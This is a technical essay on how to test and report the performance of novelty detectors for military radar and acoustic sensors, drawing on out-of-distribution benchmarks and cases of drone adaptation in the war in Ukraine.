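With CIFAR-100, fitting appeared to improve the detector by 14 points on the usual test, but it made the detector 6 points worse on a new outlier dataset.

A little geometry explains the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the arrow in feature space from the centre of the known data to the centre of the new outliers, measured in units of normal spread. A score fitted to the new outliers would look along this arrow and achieve a separation equal to its length. A score fitted to other outliers looks along a different arrow, at an angle $\theta$ to the first, and achieves only $\|\Delta\|\cos\theta$. The loss is therefore

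$$\|\Delta\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

If the scores follow bell curves, a separation of 3 gives an AUROC of 98.3%. With a cosine of 0.9, the separation falls to 2.7 and the AUROC to 97.2%. With a cosine of 0.4, they fall to 1.2 and 80.2%.

On ImageNet, the average cosine was 0.42 for inputs that reveal which known class an image resembles and 0.91 for inputs that don't, such as a sorted list of the distances to all classes. A rule like "fairly close to the T-72 but far from the BMP-2" may fit one outlier family very well and no other, while a rule like "far from even the nearest class" applies more widely. The formula predicted the measured losses closely, but calculating the angle requires images of the new outliers, so a tester cannot use the formula for an undisclosed launcher.

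Light tuning did no harm when Lee and Kang chose a single constant on one outlier dataset and tested on others. The result was practically the same as without outliers. A radar laboratory can therefore probably tune one or two settings on stand-ins safely, but it should be suspicious of a large gain from fitting hundreds of them.

Training the classifier itself on outliers does not remove the problem either. In another experiment by the group that ran the dog experiment, a network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third class for outliers. It recognized bottles and cans as outliers but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the known classes. In another of the group's experiments, outlier exposure improved detection of most outlier sets but not of handwritten digits. In the Air Force radar study, exposure helped least with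 held-out military vehicles. A launcher that looks more like a known truck than like any training outlier could be missed for the same reason as the hamsters.

### Detector rankings that reverse

A detector's rank among other detectors is no more stable than its score. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on 17 sets of known data. Two of the team work at Naval Group Pacific, part of a warship builder, but the images are ordinary photographs, drawings and satellite pictures.

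The detectors all use CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The tester supplies the names of the known classes, and the match with each name serves as its logit. The detectors use these logits in different ways:

- MSP is the ordinary softmax score, and MCM is a version that exaggerates differences between the logits less.
- GL-MCM adds matches for separate parts of the image.
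- MaxLogit uses only the best match.
- Energy combines all the matches into one total.
- NegLabel adds thousands of dictionary words as rival labels.

The seventh detector uses the Mahalanobis distance in CLIP's feature space. The table shows FPR95, the share of outliers missed, for four of the known datasets. The last two columns cover 16 of the 17 known datasets, because the outliers for the remaining one included some of its own images.

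| Detector | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite images | CIFAR-100 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68% | 77% | 98% | 87% | 64% | 98% |
| MCM | 61% | 23% | 98% | 83% | 56% | 98% |
| GL-MCM | 51% | 47% | 88% | 68% | 52% | 96% |
| MaxLogit | 75% | 2% | 61% | 65% | 51% | 100% |
| Energy | 97% | 21% | 22% | 78% | 68% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 96% | 2% | 0% | 39% | 35% | 96% |
| NegLabel | 47% | 2% | 38% | 89% | 37% | 89% |

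Each of the seven detectors missed more than 80% of the outliers for at least one known dataset. NegLabel was the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score missed almost none of the outliers on satellite images but 96% of them on ImageNet.

De la Jara and colleagues explain most of these reversals by the level and sharpness of the logits. Level is the strength of the best match, and sharpness is how far the best match exceeds the average match. An invented example with three classes shows the difference.

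| Image | Tank | Truck | Carrier | Level | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (a known tank) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.067 |
| B (a weak match everywhere) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| C (a strong match everywhere) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.007 |

Image B is suspicious because nothing matches it well, and image C because everything does. Softmax gives the same result when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount, so MCM gives B the same score as A and cannot detect it. MaxLogit cannot detect C because it uses only the largest logit, which is the same for A and C.

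Whether level or sharpness works better depends on the known data. A typical ImageNet photograph matches one of the 1,000 class names much better than the rest, so sharpness separates known images from outliers. Satellite images don't clearly match any of their class names, even when they belong to a known class, so sharpness barely separates them from outliers and MCM misses 98% of the outliers. For the bird photographs, level works almost perfectly, so MaxLogit misses 2% of outliers and MCM misses 23%.

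NegLabel depends on a third kind of evidence, the coverage of its dictionary. It picks nearly the same rival words whatever the known data are. Its miss rate for outliers was 13 percentage points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38 points higher on handwritten digits. A radar laboratory that made a similar list of rival vehicles could include only vehicles it knew about.

The audit varies the known data, but a new adversary system changes only the outliers. The reversals are therefore more direct evidence about moving a detector to another radar or another set of vehicles than about detecting a new launcher. Some of the failures may also be exaggerated, because De la Jara and colleagues did not remove known objects from the outliers that most of the datasets shared. On the five benchmarks with their own outlier sets, MaxLogit and GL-MCM stayed below 80%, but the other five detectors still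 exceeded 80% at least once.

The same study also tested MCM on different sets of outliers while keeping ImageNet as the known data. MCM missed 32% of the nature photographs, 60% of the textures and 80% of the images in NINCO, the set that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked by hand. A tester who had only the nature photographs would have reported a detection rate of 68%, even though MCM caught only 20% of the NINCO images.

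Here too, an input's level (how strongly it matches the known classes) and its sharpness (how clearly one class stands out) can give different answers about whether it is novel. In one example, a texture matched the known classes strongly, but no single class stood out. In another, a street scene matched unusually weakly, but "truck" was the clear winner. A new launcher could look novel in either way, and the tester does not know which.

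Replacing the network can change a detector's score even when the known data and the outliers stay the same. When CIFAR-100 was the known data and handwritten digits were the outliers, the MCM detector missed 62% of the digits using CLIP, 100% using a second vision-language model and 8% using a third.

Different training can have a similar effect on networks of one design. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No detector was best for every recipe. The detectors' average performance improved as the classifier's accuracy rose to the level of the standard recipe, then declined slightly as newer recipes raised accuracy further. If a contractor retrains a radar classifier to improve its accuracy, the tester should repeat the stand-in tests, because the detector may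 have become worse.

### An adversary chooses what to field

An adversary chooses which systems to build and when to reveal them, and may know something about the detector. A new system is therefore not a random draw from past ones, and its differences from the stand-ins may be deliberate.

Suppose a detector misses 5% of the designs that an adversary is considering. If the adversary picks one without regard to the detector, the chance of a miss is 5%. If the adversary can test its designs against a copy of the detector, it needs only one that evades detection. With 10 designs that each have an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With 50 designs, it is about 92%. Real designs share parts and shapes, so their chances are not independent, but searching still raises the adversary's chance of finding one that the detector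 misses.

To find a detector's blind spots, an adversary would need to capture or steal it, or build a good imitation. MSTAR and most detection methods are public, which helps with building an imitation. Yoon and colleagues found that detectors of similar design often fail on the same images, so an imitation might reveal some of the real detector's blind spots. Keeping the training data, features and threshold secret makes this harder, but a tester should not assume they will stay secret for as long as the detector is in service.

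An adversary's unseen systems may be hard to flag as novel even if the adversary knows nothing about the detector. An army that wants to hide a launcher from human analysts may put it on an ordinary truck or under a false superstructure, which also makes it look more like the known data to a detector. Foreign archives mainly contain data on systems that their owners paraded, exported, used in combat or failed to hide. The systems an army has kept hidden may differ from these in ways that make them harder to recognize.

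Many new systems will not be designed to evade detection. Designers also care about range, cost and reliability, and a new vehicle is often a modest change to an old one. For such systems, scores from holding out past vehicles in rotation may be a reasonable guide to how well the detector will work. The scores are least reliable for systems whose owners have put real effort into concealment, and missing one of those may harm the air force most.

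The total variation bound does not assume that the unseen system is drawn at random, so it still holds when an adversary chooses the system. But that choice also determines how far the system is from the stand-ins, and the distance need not be small.

### Rejecting detectors on poor scores

Defenders of stand-in testing can reply that it is still good for ruling out bad detectors. Few people would trust a detector that misses most of the held-out vehicles to detect a new one.

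The bound applies in both directions, so a poor score on the stand-ins does not prove that the detector will miss the launcher. A detector that catches 20% of the stand-ins could catch up to 50% of the launcher's images if the distance is 0.3, and all of them if the distance is 0.8 or more.

The better argument for rejecting the detector is the air force's own requirement. If the detector has to catch any plausible new vehicle, missing one is enough to fail it, whether that vehicle comes from a red team or an archive. This argument holds only for stand-ins that might really appear.

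Applied too broadly, the rule would eliminate every detector in the audit, because each one missed more than 80% of the outliers in at least one test. A radar laboratory should decide before testing which outlier families a detector can be rejected for missing, and choose those families for their military relevance. Poor scores can then rule out some detectors, but they cannot show that any of the remaining detectors is good enough.

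### Combining different scores

De la Jara and colleagues propose combining scores. If each score misses a different kind of outlier, a detector can flag an image when any one of several scores is unusual. Their method, the Complementary Evidence Guard, adds measures of level and sharpness to an existing detector's score. It converts all three into percentiles among known images and takes the lowest. An image at the 60th percentile for the original score, the 55th for level and the 2nd for sharpness gets a 2, so the detector probably flags it. The method needs about 1,000 unlabelled known images to calculate the percentiles and another 1,000 to set the threshold, but no outliers.

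On the five standard benchmarks, the guard reduced the average FPR95 of every detector:

| Detector | Alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 68.0% | 32.1% |
| NegLabel | 56.4% | 29.2% |
| MCM | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| MaxLogit | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 40.0% | 21.7% |
| GL-MCM | 38.1% | 28.8% |

The choice of detector also mattered much less with the guard. Energy and GL-MCM differed by 30 percentage points without it but by only 3 with it. Stricter flagging does not explain the gain, because replacing level and sharpness with random numbers raised MCM's FPR95 to 54.1%.

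The guard helped much less with difficult outliers. With ImageNet as the known data, it cut the share of nature photographs that MCM missed from 32% to 16%, but cut the share of NINCO images missed only from 80% to 72%. With another set of everyday photographs as the known data, it raised the share of the same nature photographs that MCM missed from 60% to 77%.

De la Jara and colleagues explain that an outlier can look ordinary on all three measures, in which case the detector misses it. The extra measures then make detection worse, because each also flags some known images. To keep accepting 95% of known images, a detector with three independent measures can let each flag only about 1.7% of them, compared with 5% for a single measure. An adversary could exploit this weakness by making a launcher resemble a known truck in both level and sharpness.

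The guard was also less reliable with other networks. De la Jara and colleagues had developed it on smaller versions of the same five benchmarks. When they applied it to MCM with CLIP and two other vision-language models, 5 of the 15 results got worse. In a larger test with nine networks, the largest loss was 16 percentage points. A gentler version limited the largest loss to 1 point, but it improved results by only 1.5 points on average, and they designed it after seeing the earlier failures.

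*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also covers combined scores and is more pessimistic about them. Adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on two other outlier sets. Both scores come from the same features, so neither can detect a difference that the network has not learned. Combining scores takes little enough work that a radar laboratory could try it on its held-out vehicles. A second sensor or a direct measurement of the vehicle might add more, because it can supply information missing from the network's features.

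### Physical limits on new systems

The total variation bound covers every possible distribution of images, but an adversary has to build something that works. A launcher needs an engine, a way to cross rough ground and room for its missile. It has to fit on roads and bridges, and its radar echo depends on its shape and materials. No real launcher will look like random noise or a handwritten digit, so the worst case under the bound may be physically impossible.

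This is a fair objection to reading the bound as a forecast, but physical limits help the detector less than one might expect, because they rule out mainly the strangest images, which a good detector should catch anyway. They still allow plenty of vehicles that resemble known ones, such as an ordinary lorry carrying a missile inside a closed steel shipping container. Radar waves do not pass through the steel, so the echo is that of a container lorry. A detector that works from one SAR image could flag it only by also flagging similar lorries.

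Physical limits are more useful when they force a new system to look different. Suppose a rigid missile is 12 metres long and needs a carrier at least as long, while the longest known vehicle is 9 metres. At a resolution of 0.3 metres, the 3-metre difference covers ten resolution cells, and paint or a false cab cannot shorten the missile. A program that measures vehicle length could use this gap, and a gap between known data and outliers is one of the conditions under which the impossibility theorems no longer apply.

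An ordinary novelty detector may not benefit from the gap in length. If the classifier can tell its ten vehicles apart without using their length, its features may not record length accurately, just as the network trained on cats had not learned what distinguishes a dog. The laboratory can check this by simulating known vehicles at different lengths and seeing whether the novelty score changes. It also has to test whether the length measurement still works when the vehicle stands beside a wall or another vehicle. Even then, the argument applies only to carriers of long, rigid missiles, and an adversary can evade a length test by building a shorter missile.

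## Why a peacetime score may not hold in a crisis

Most tests of a novelty detector vary the outliers and leave the known data unchanged, but a crisis changes both. Jamming adds noise to radar images of familiar tanks as well as new launchers. Shrapnel may knock out part of a sensor. Crews that used to park their vehicles in rows hide them under trees and nets, and the roads fill with refugees and improvised convoys. The detector may therefore give known types of vehicle higher novelty scores than in peacetime. The old threshold then produces more false alarms than the tester measured.

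### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose that novelty scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. In peacetime, known inputs average 0 and images of a certain launcher average 4. Jamming then raises the scores of known inputs by δ and leaves the launcher's scores where they were. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, a threshold of λ gives

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(\delta - \lambda), \qquad \text{detection rate} = \Phi(4 - \lambda)$$

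The table shows what happens when δ is one standard deviation.

| Conditions | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 2.33 | 1% | 95% |
| Crisis, old threshold | 2.33 | 9% | 95% |
| Crisis, raised threshold | 3.33 | 1% | 75% |

The shift multiplies the false-alarm rate by nine. Raising the threshold to 3.33 brings the rate back to 1%, but the detector then misses one in four images of the launcher instead of one in twenty.

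The middle row may be the worst for an operator. If 10,000 known inputs and 10 launcher images arrive each day, about one flag in 12 shows a launcher in peacetime, but only about one in 100 does after the shift. A busy crew may then stop checking the flags.

Even a shift of 0.3 standard deviations doubles the false-alarm rate, to 2.1%. The relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds. A detector set for 0.1% false alarms would produce 1.8% after a shift of one standard deviation, 18 times as many. The same shift lowers the AUROC only from 99.8% to 98.3%.

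Shifts of this size are realistic. When Rainey and colleagues set a threshold for 1% false alarms on simulated images, it flagged 16% to 32% of real images of known vehicles. If the scores follow bell curves, that is a shift of 1.3 to 1.9 standard deviations. The shift came from the difference between simulated and real images, without any jamming.

The example assumes that jamming doesn't change the launcher's scores. If jamming also raised them by one standard deviation, the higher threshold would restore both peacetime rates. If heavy noise made all images look alike, the two curves would move toward each other and no threshold would work well. A tester therefore has to run both the stand-ins and the known inputs under jamming.

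Resetting the threshold on fresh data from the crisis may not solve the problem, because that data may contain the launchers. Suppose that launchers make up 2% of recent inputs and the unit picks a threshold that flags 1% of all inputs. Even a detector that ranked every launcher as more novel than anything else would then catch only half of them. To avoid this, analysts would have to label a random sample of recent inputs by hand and set the threshold using only the inputs of known types, when they have little time to spare.

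### Familiar conditions that become common

Some conditions don't change in a crisis except to become more or less common. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on clear images and 8% on jammed ones. If 2% of images are jammed in peacetime, the overall rate is 0.65%. If 40% are jammed in a crisis, it rises to 3.5%, even though the rate for each condition is the same. A tester who has measured those separate rates can calculate the overall rate for any mix of conditions, which makes them much more useful than the average.

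Some methods tolerate this kind of change fairly well. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds only if a background variable has the same distribution in the clean data and the test data. In simulations, the researchers violated this condition by shifting the variable's average or widening its spread, and the share of flags that were false did not rise. Narrowing the spread raised that share somewhat, but it stayed near the target even when they halved the variance. These simulations changed how common each value of the variable was, so they don't cover a form of jamming that nobody has recorded, because the tester has no separate rate for it to reweight.

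Designers must also decide whether a detector should flag a known tank in smoke, and benchmarks differ on this. In the "full-spectrum" design that *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses as an additional test, altered images of known classes count as known data, so flagging one is a false alarm. This makes the task harder. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that when such changes are mild, many users would rather have a classifier that keeps working than one that raises an alarm. An air force would probably want the tank's label and a separate warning that the sensor is degraded. If the same flag covers new objects and degraded sensors, the operator cannot tell whether a new launcher or a damaged antenna triggered it.

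### Wartime reserve modes

In its joint doctrine on electronic warfare, the US Department of Defense defines wartime reserve modes as characteristics and operating procedures that help most if an opponent does not know or understand them before their first use. An opponent that knew them in advance could exploit or neutralize them. The definition covers sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. For example, an air-defence radar might use one set of frequencies and pulse patterns in every exercise and switch to another when a war begins.

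A library of signals collected in peacetime may list every radar that the other side owns, but only with the settings its crews were willing to use while others were listening. Recording for another ten years would give a very precise false-alarm rate for those settings but add no examples of the settings held in reserve.

When the reserve mode appears, a radar-warning receiver that compares pulses with its library may find no match, or may match them to the wrong radar, perhaps a harmless one. A novelty detector could help with wrong matches if the new pulses lie far enough from everything in the library. The tester cannot check whether they do, because the radar is known but its reserve-mode signal is a target novelty. Reserve modes also cost less than new weapons, since a crew can often change a signal in software, and the change can take effect everywhere at once.

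A force's own reserve modes cause the opposite problem. On the first day of a war, friendly radars and radios may start sending signals missing from the detector's known data, and the detector may flag them all. Test data for these modes exist, because somebody in the same armed forces knows the settings. A tester with the right clearance could run them through the detector in a shielded laboratory. The definition of reserve modes includes threat recognition, so the detector's own wartime settings may be a reserve mode too. If so, a peacetime test would not cover the settings used in war.

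### Fibre-optic drones and radio detectors

The war in Ukraine has produced two documented cases in which detection systems built for known signals encountered something different. The first involves small attack drones, most of which used to send video to the pilot and receive commands by radio, so receivers could detect these signals and jammers could block them. A fibre-optic drone sends and receives everything through a thin cable that it unrolls behind it. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian FENEK Acoustic Systems Now Capable of Detecting Cruise Missiles* notes that such drones emit no radio signals and that electronic intelligence cannot detect them. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's FENEK acoustic system now detects cruise missiles*, Russian forces increasingly used them for this reason.

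Both sides shifted to fibre-optic drones quickly and on a large scale. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models grew from about a fifth of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard to 70%. If an opponent made the same shift, a radio detector that caught 95% of radio-controlled drones and no fibre-optic ones would fall from catching 76% of all drones to 28.5%, while its score on radio-controlled drones would still be 95%.

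The method then spread to larger aircraft. In July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, described a Russian test of a winged fibre-optic drone with a planned range of 50 kilometres and a warhead of up to 10 kilograms (InternetUA, *Ворог випробовує новий дрон-"невидимку" на оптоволокні*, 2026). He said its main purpose was to avoid Ukrainian radio reconnaissance, and that flying low would also make it harder to see on radar. By 19 November, about four months after the test, he was reporting wider use of fibre-optic Molniya drones in several front-line areas (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026).

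Public reports do not include a count of the fibre-optic drones that radio detectors missed, but a detector that relies only on the control signal must miss all of them, because there is no signal to receive. A novelty detector attached to the same receiver would also have missed them, because it can score only what the receiver picks up, which in this case is ordinary background. A detection rate measured on recorded inputs leaves out every target that produces no input, so the test plan should include targets that are silent, dark or otherwise hidden from the sensor.

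Ukraine adapted by using other methods. The FENEK system uses networked microphones to listen for the drone itself, and Chapple's *«Розумний колючий дріт»* ("Smart barbed wire") describes a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cables. The adaptation was still incomplete in November 2026, when Beskrestnov called the new Molniya drones hard to detect.

### Jet-powered drones and acoustic networks

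Microphones have a similar weakness when the engine changes. Ukraine's Sky Fortress network has about 14,000 acoustic sensors, each with a microphone in a curved dish, and uses machine learning to detect and locate possible drones. It picks out Shahed attack drones by their "signature lawnmower hum" (UNITED24 Media, *Sky Fortress*). Kaszeta (2026), in *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system*, writes that the network's developers reportedly built it for Shahed-type drones. It seems to have worked well against them. Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* reports that an American missile-defence advocate who knew the system said it detected most of the Russian attack drones.

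The hum comes from a piston engine and a propeller, which Russia has since replaced with a jet engine on a growing share of its drones. *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the first jet-powered model in Ukraine to January 2024. Large numbers came much later. *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) cites an air force spokesman who said that five times as many arrived in July 2026 as in June. By November, about 44% of Russian attack drones had jet engines, according to a tally in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). Euromaidan Press reported that Kyiv residents could hear the difference after one attack, describing a whistle that matched a jet.

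It is much less clear how many the microphones missed. Vivdych (2026), in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*, reports an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, that a silent final approach may let jet drones get past some acoustic sensors. This warning doesn't include a miss rate.

Interception figures are a poor substitute for detection figures. Ukraine shot down about 95% of piston-engined drones at its peak, but only 82% of all attack drones in November 2026, by Owl Insight's count. If the rate for piston-engined drones was still 95%, the rate for jet-powered drones was about 66%. But jet-powered drones have top speeds of 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, compared with about 185 for the older model, so many may have outrun interceptors even though they had been accurately tracked.

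Even when the microphones work, detecting a faster drone is less useful because it leaves less time to respond. FENEK's manufacturer gives a range of 3 kilometres for Shahed-type drones. An older drone covers that distance in 58 seconds, and a jet at 500 kilometres an hour covers it in 22 seconds. A tester who counts only detections would give both detections the same score.

The defence had a long time to prepare. An engineer on a Ukrainian interceptor project told the Kyiv Independent that the slow introduction of jets had given his team warning. Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor entered service on 21 August 2026, more than two and a half years after the first jet drone appeared. The acoustic problem may be easier to fix, at least while the engine is running, because jets are loud. FENEK's manufacturer gives a range of 5 kilometres for cruise missiles, farther than for Shaheds.

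As far as public descriptions show, Sky Fortress and the smaller Zvook network are signature matchers, which look for sounds they have learned and do not measure how unfamiliar a sound is. AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors' voices to detecting missiles* describes how engineers trained Zvook on recordings from the internet and the military, and kept adding more. The case is therefore evidence that known signatures go out of date, but not direct evidence of how well a novelty detector would have performed. A novelty detector might well have flagged the first jet whistle, but it might also have flagged generators, explosions and every other sound the war brought.

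### One drone type that kept changing

Jet engines were the most audible of several changes to the drones. According to CSIS, Russian engineers try a modification in combat, keep it if it works and adapt again within weeks. Several of the changes could have altered the sensor readings produced by the same type of drone.

| When | Change to the Geran drone | Sensors it could affect |
|---|---|---|
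| 2023 | Foam layer in the airframe, which may mask radar echoes | Radar |
| November 2023 | Black paint for night attacks | Cameras |
| November 2023 | Mobile-phone modem taped to the tail fin | Radio receivers |
| From 2025 | Air-to-air missile on top of some drones | Radar, cameras |
| Summer 2025 | Radio modems that link drones into a network | Radio receivers |
| 2026 | New airframes with jet engines | Microphones, radar |

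The modems made the drones easier to detect by radio, since the earliest Gerans had no link to an operator. So adaptation does not always work against the defender. But if a detector's known data had included the Geran of early 2023, its false-alarm rate or detection rate would have changed several times over the next three years. An annual test would have been out of date for most of each year.

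These cases come from a long war in which both sides had time to learn. A reserve mode may do most of its damage in the first days of a crisis, before either side has had that time.

### Exercises as test data

A large exercise is the closest most forces can get to crisis conditions in peacetime. *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NATO's assistance command for Ukraine (NSATU), recommends frequent live-fire and simulated exercises to validate acoustic sensors, their links with other systems and their operators' skill.

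For a novelty detector, the main benefit of an exercise is that the tester knows which vehicles took part. Every flag on a known type is therefore a false alarm, even if the vehicle was under a net or beside a burning hulk. Comparing the false-alarm rate in the exercise with the usual one directly measures the shift. The exercise also shows whether crews still check flags when there are hundreds.

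Images from the same exercise are not independent, and neither are images from the same simulated scenario. If the false-alarm rate is 2% in one exercise, 3% in a second and 12% in a third, pooling the images into one rate with a narrow interval would be misleading, and the 12% rate in particular would need an explanation.

Exercises also leave out some of what matters most. Safety rules and civilian use of the spectrum limit how strongly forces can jam. Participants hold back their reserve modes because foreign sensors may be recording. The units playing the enemy usually drive their own side's vehicles, and nobody fires at the sensors.

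### Injected sensor faults

Fault injection covers some of these gaps with little effort. The tester damages recordings of known inputs, for example by deleting radar pulses, adding interference, muting a microphone or shifting a clock. The correct label stays the same, so the tester can easily measure the false-alarm rate at each level of damage. It would be useful to report the level of damage, such as 10% of pulses lost, at which false alarms exceed an agreed limit.

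The tester should damage the stand-ins in the same way as the ordinary inputs and compare how often the detector flags each. Heavy damage may make inputs look so strange that the detector flags nearly all of them. Its detection rate then approaches 100%, but it can no longer distinguish novel inputs from ordinary ones.

Test results also depend on where the fault is introduced. A real jammer affects the raw echoes, and the receiver may respond by lowering its sensitivity, so weak targets disappear before they reach the classifier. Adding noise to the finished image leaves out this loss and understates the problem. A battle may also produce several faults at once, and ten kinds of fault can combine into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

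Good results on artificial damage may not carry over to natural changes, as *ODP-Bench* found for methods that predict a classifier's accuracy. Fault injection is best at finding thresholds that fail easily. It cannot show that a threshold will still work when traffic follows a new pattern or the landscape is full of wreckage.

### Recordings from past crises

Recordings from a real war contain both the shifted known data and genuine outliers, and they allow a test close to the real task. An acoustic laboratory with access to Ukrainian recordings could train a detector only on sounds from before January 2024, set its threshold on the same period, and then play it the later recordings in order. The first jet drones would be new to the detector, as they were to the defenders. The laboratory could count how many jet drones passed before the detector flagged one, and how many false alarms other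 sounds caused in the meantime.

The test is fair only if the designers don't use what they have learned since. A designer who knows that jets are coming can easily choose features that respond to them, and if a network was pretrained on general sounds from the internet, its training data may already include thousands of jet engines.

Ukraine's recordings are also a sample of only one war. They may be a good guide to another war with cheap drones over flat country, but a poor one to a crisis at sea. They are also biased, because an acoustic archive contains only what the microphones picked up. A drone that approached silently left no recording, so a replay would not count it as a miss. Wreckage and radar tracks reveal some of these drones, and the laboratory should add them to the misses.

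## Reporting the result and deciding whether to accept the detector

The official who decides whether to field a detector has usually not run the tests and has to rely on a written report. An average detection rate leaves out most of what the tester learned, so the report should also contain:

- the claim under test, with the required detection and false-alarm rates;
- the threshold, with proof that the tester fixed it before testing;
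- the detection rate for each outlier family, with an interval;
- the worst family's rate next to the mean;
- the origin of every stand-in;
- the target novelties that nobody could test.

### A one-page example

All numbers in this example are invented. The first table gives the terms of the test and the main results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector flags at least 90% of images from each listed family, at a false-alarm rate of at most 1% |
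| Threshold | 0.71, set on known data and deposited with an independent office a week before the test |
| False-alarm rate, normal conditions | 50 of 10,000 (0.5%, 95% interval 0.37–0.66%) |
| False-alarm rate, simulated jamming | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%, 95% interval 2.9–5.4%) |
| Mean detection rate | 93% |
| Worst family | 40% |
| Controls | The detector also flags 30% of simulated images of known vehicles |
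| Not tested | Launchers inside shipping containers; jamming stronger than exercises allow; any system that nobody on the red team imagined |

The second table lists the outlier families, with 200 independent images of each.

| Outlier family | Origin | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian lorry | Measured for this test | 100% | 98–100% |
| Mobile crane | Measured for this test | 99.5% | 97–100% |
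| Combine harvester | Measured for this test | 99% | 96–100% |
| Rocket launcher | Simulated | 99.5% | 97–100% |
| Air-defence radar | Simulated | 99% | 96–100% |
| Bridge layer | Simulated | 99% | 96–100% |
| Mine-clearing vehicle | Red team, borrowed from an ally | 98.5% | 96–100% |
| Anti-aircraft gun | Held-out class, retrained classifier | 98% | 95–99% |
| Personnel carrier | Held-out class, retrained classifier | 97.5% | 94–99% |
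| Launcher on a known truck's chassis | Red team, full-size mock-up | 40% | 33–47% |

The detector misses three in five images of the last family, which may be the best imitation of a real new launcher on the list. A report with only the mean would still look like a pass, because the mean is above the required 90%. De la Jara and colleagues call for worst-case reporting for the same reason, after auditing 17 known datasets.

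Pooling the images can hide the failure even more. If the tester had made 2,000 images of each simulated vehicle instead of 200, the share of all images flagged would have risen from 93% to 97.5%, with no change in the detector. The mean should therefore give each family equal weight.

The tester should not lower the threshold after seeing the 40%, because that would turn the mock-up into tuning data.

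Each 95% interval has up to a 5% risk of missing the true rate, so for ten independent families the risk that at least one interval misses is up to 40%. The tester can calculate each interval at the 99.5% level to be 95% confident in all ten together. The worst family's interval then widens to roughly 30–50%, still far below the requirement.

For a detector that watches a continuous stream of inputs, the report should also include SAIL-ON's measure of how many novel inputs pass before the detector first raises a flag.

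### Why families, not images, are the sample

The 2,000 images show quite precisely how often the detector would flag more images of the same ten families. The 95% interval for the pooled rate is about 92% to 94%. But the air force wants to know how often the detector would flag images of an eleventh family. For that purpose the sample size is ten, because each family supplies only one detection rate.

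The standard formula for a 95% interval around a mean gives 80% to 106% for those ten rates. The upper end is impossible, which shows that a bell curve poorly describes nine rates near 99% and one of 40%. Taking ten times as many images of each family would shrink the first interval to about a third of its width but barely change the second.

Counting passes and failures avoids the bell curve. Suppose that a family passes if the detector flags at least 90% of its images, and that the detector would fail a share θ of all families in some population. If the tester draws $m$ families at random from that population, the chance that all of them pass is $(1-\theta)^m$. The 95% upper bound is the largest θ for which this chance is still at least 5%:

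$$\theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

If one family fails, the same binomial reasoning gives a higher bound.

| Families tested | Upper bound if all pass | Upper bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 8% |
| 93 | 3% | Just under 5% |

A detector that succeeds on all ten families could therefore still fail on a quarter of all families. In the example, where the detector failed on one family, it could fail on as many as 39%. Holding out each of MSTAR's ten vehicle types could never give an upper bound below 26%, and the 40 types in ATRNet-STAR could give 7% at best.

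The calculation also assumes that the families are independent. Three launchers that one analyst drew for one simulator share the same mistakes, so they may count as little more than one family.

Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior belief, give slightly better-looking numbers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the main US policy on operational testing, encourages their use. If the tester starts by treating every value of θ as equally plausible, then after ten passes the chance that the next family fails is 1 in 12, or about 8%, and the 95% upper bound on θ is 24%.

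Both approaches assume that the next family is drawn at random from the same population as the tested ones. For civilian vehicles, a tester can meet this assumption by listing the lorry models registered in a region, drawing 59 at random and flying the radar over one of each. If the detector passes on all 59, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 5% of the models on the list.

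An adversary breaks the assumption by choosing what to build. It may field one of the few designs in the population that the detector misses, or a design from outside the population. A bound over military families is therefore best reported as applying only to the tester's collection of stand-ins.

### US rules on unfamiliar inputs

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main US rules for operational tests of such systems. The rules focus on supervised learning, which includes radar classifiers, and exclude generative AI. Every program must have an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The dataset must include out-of-distribution samples, which are meant to show whether the system is robust when field conditions vary or change.

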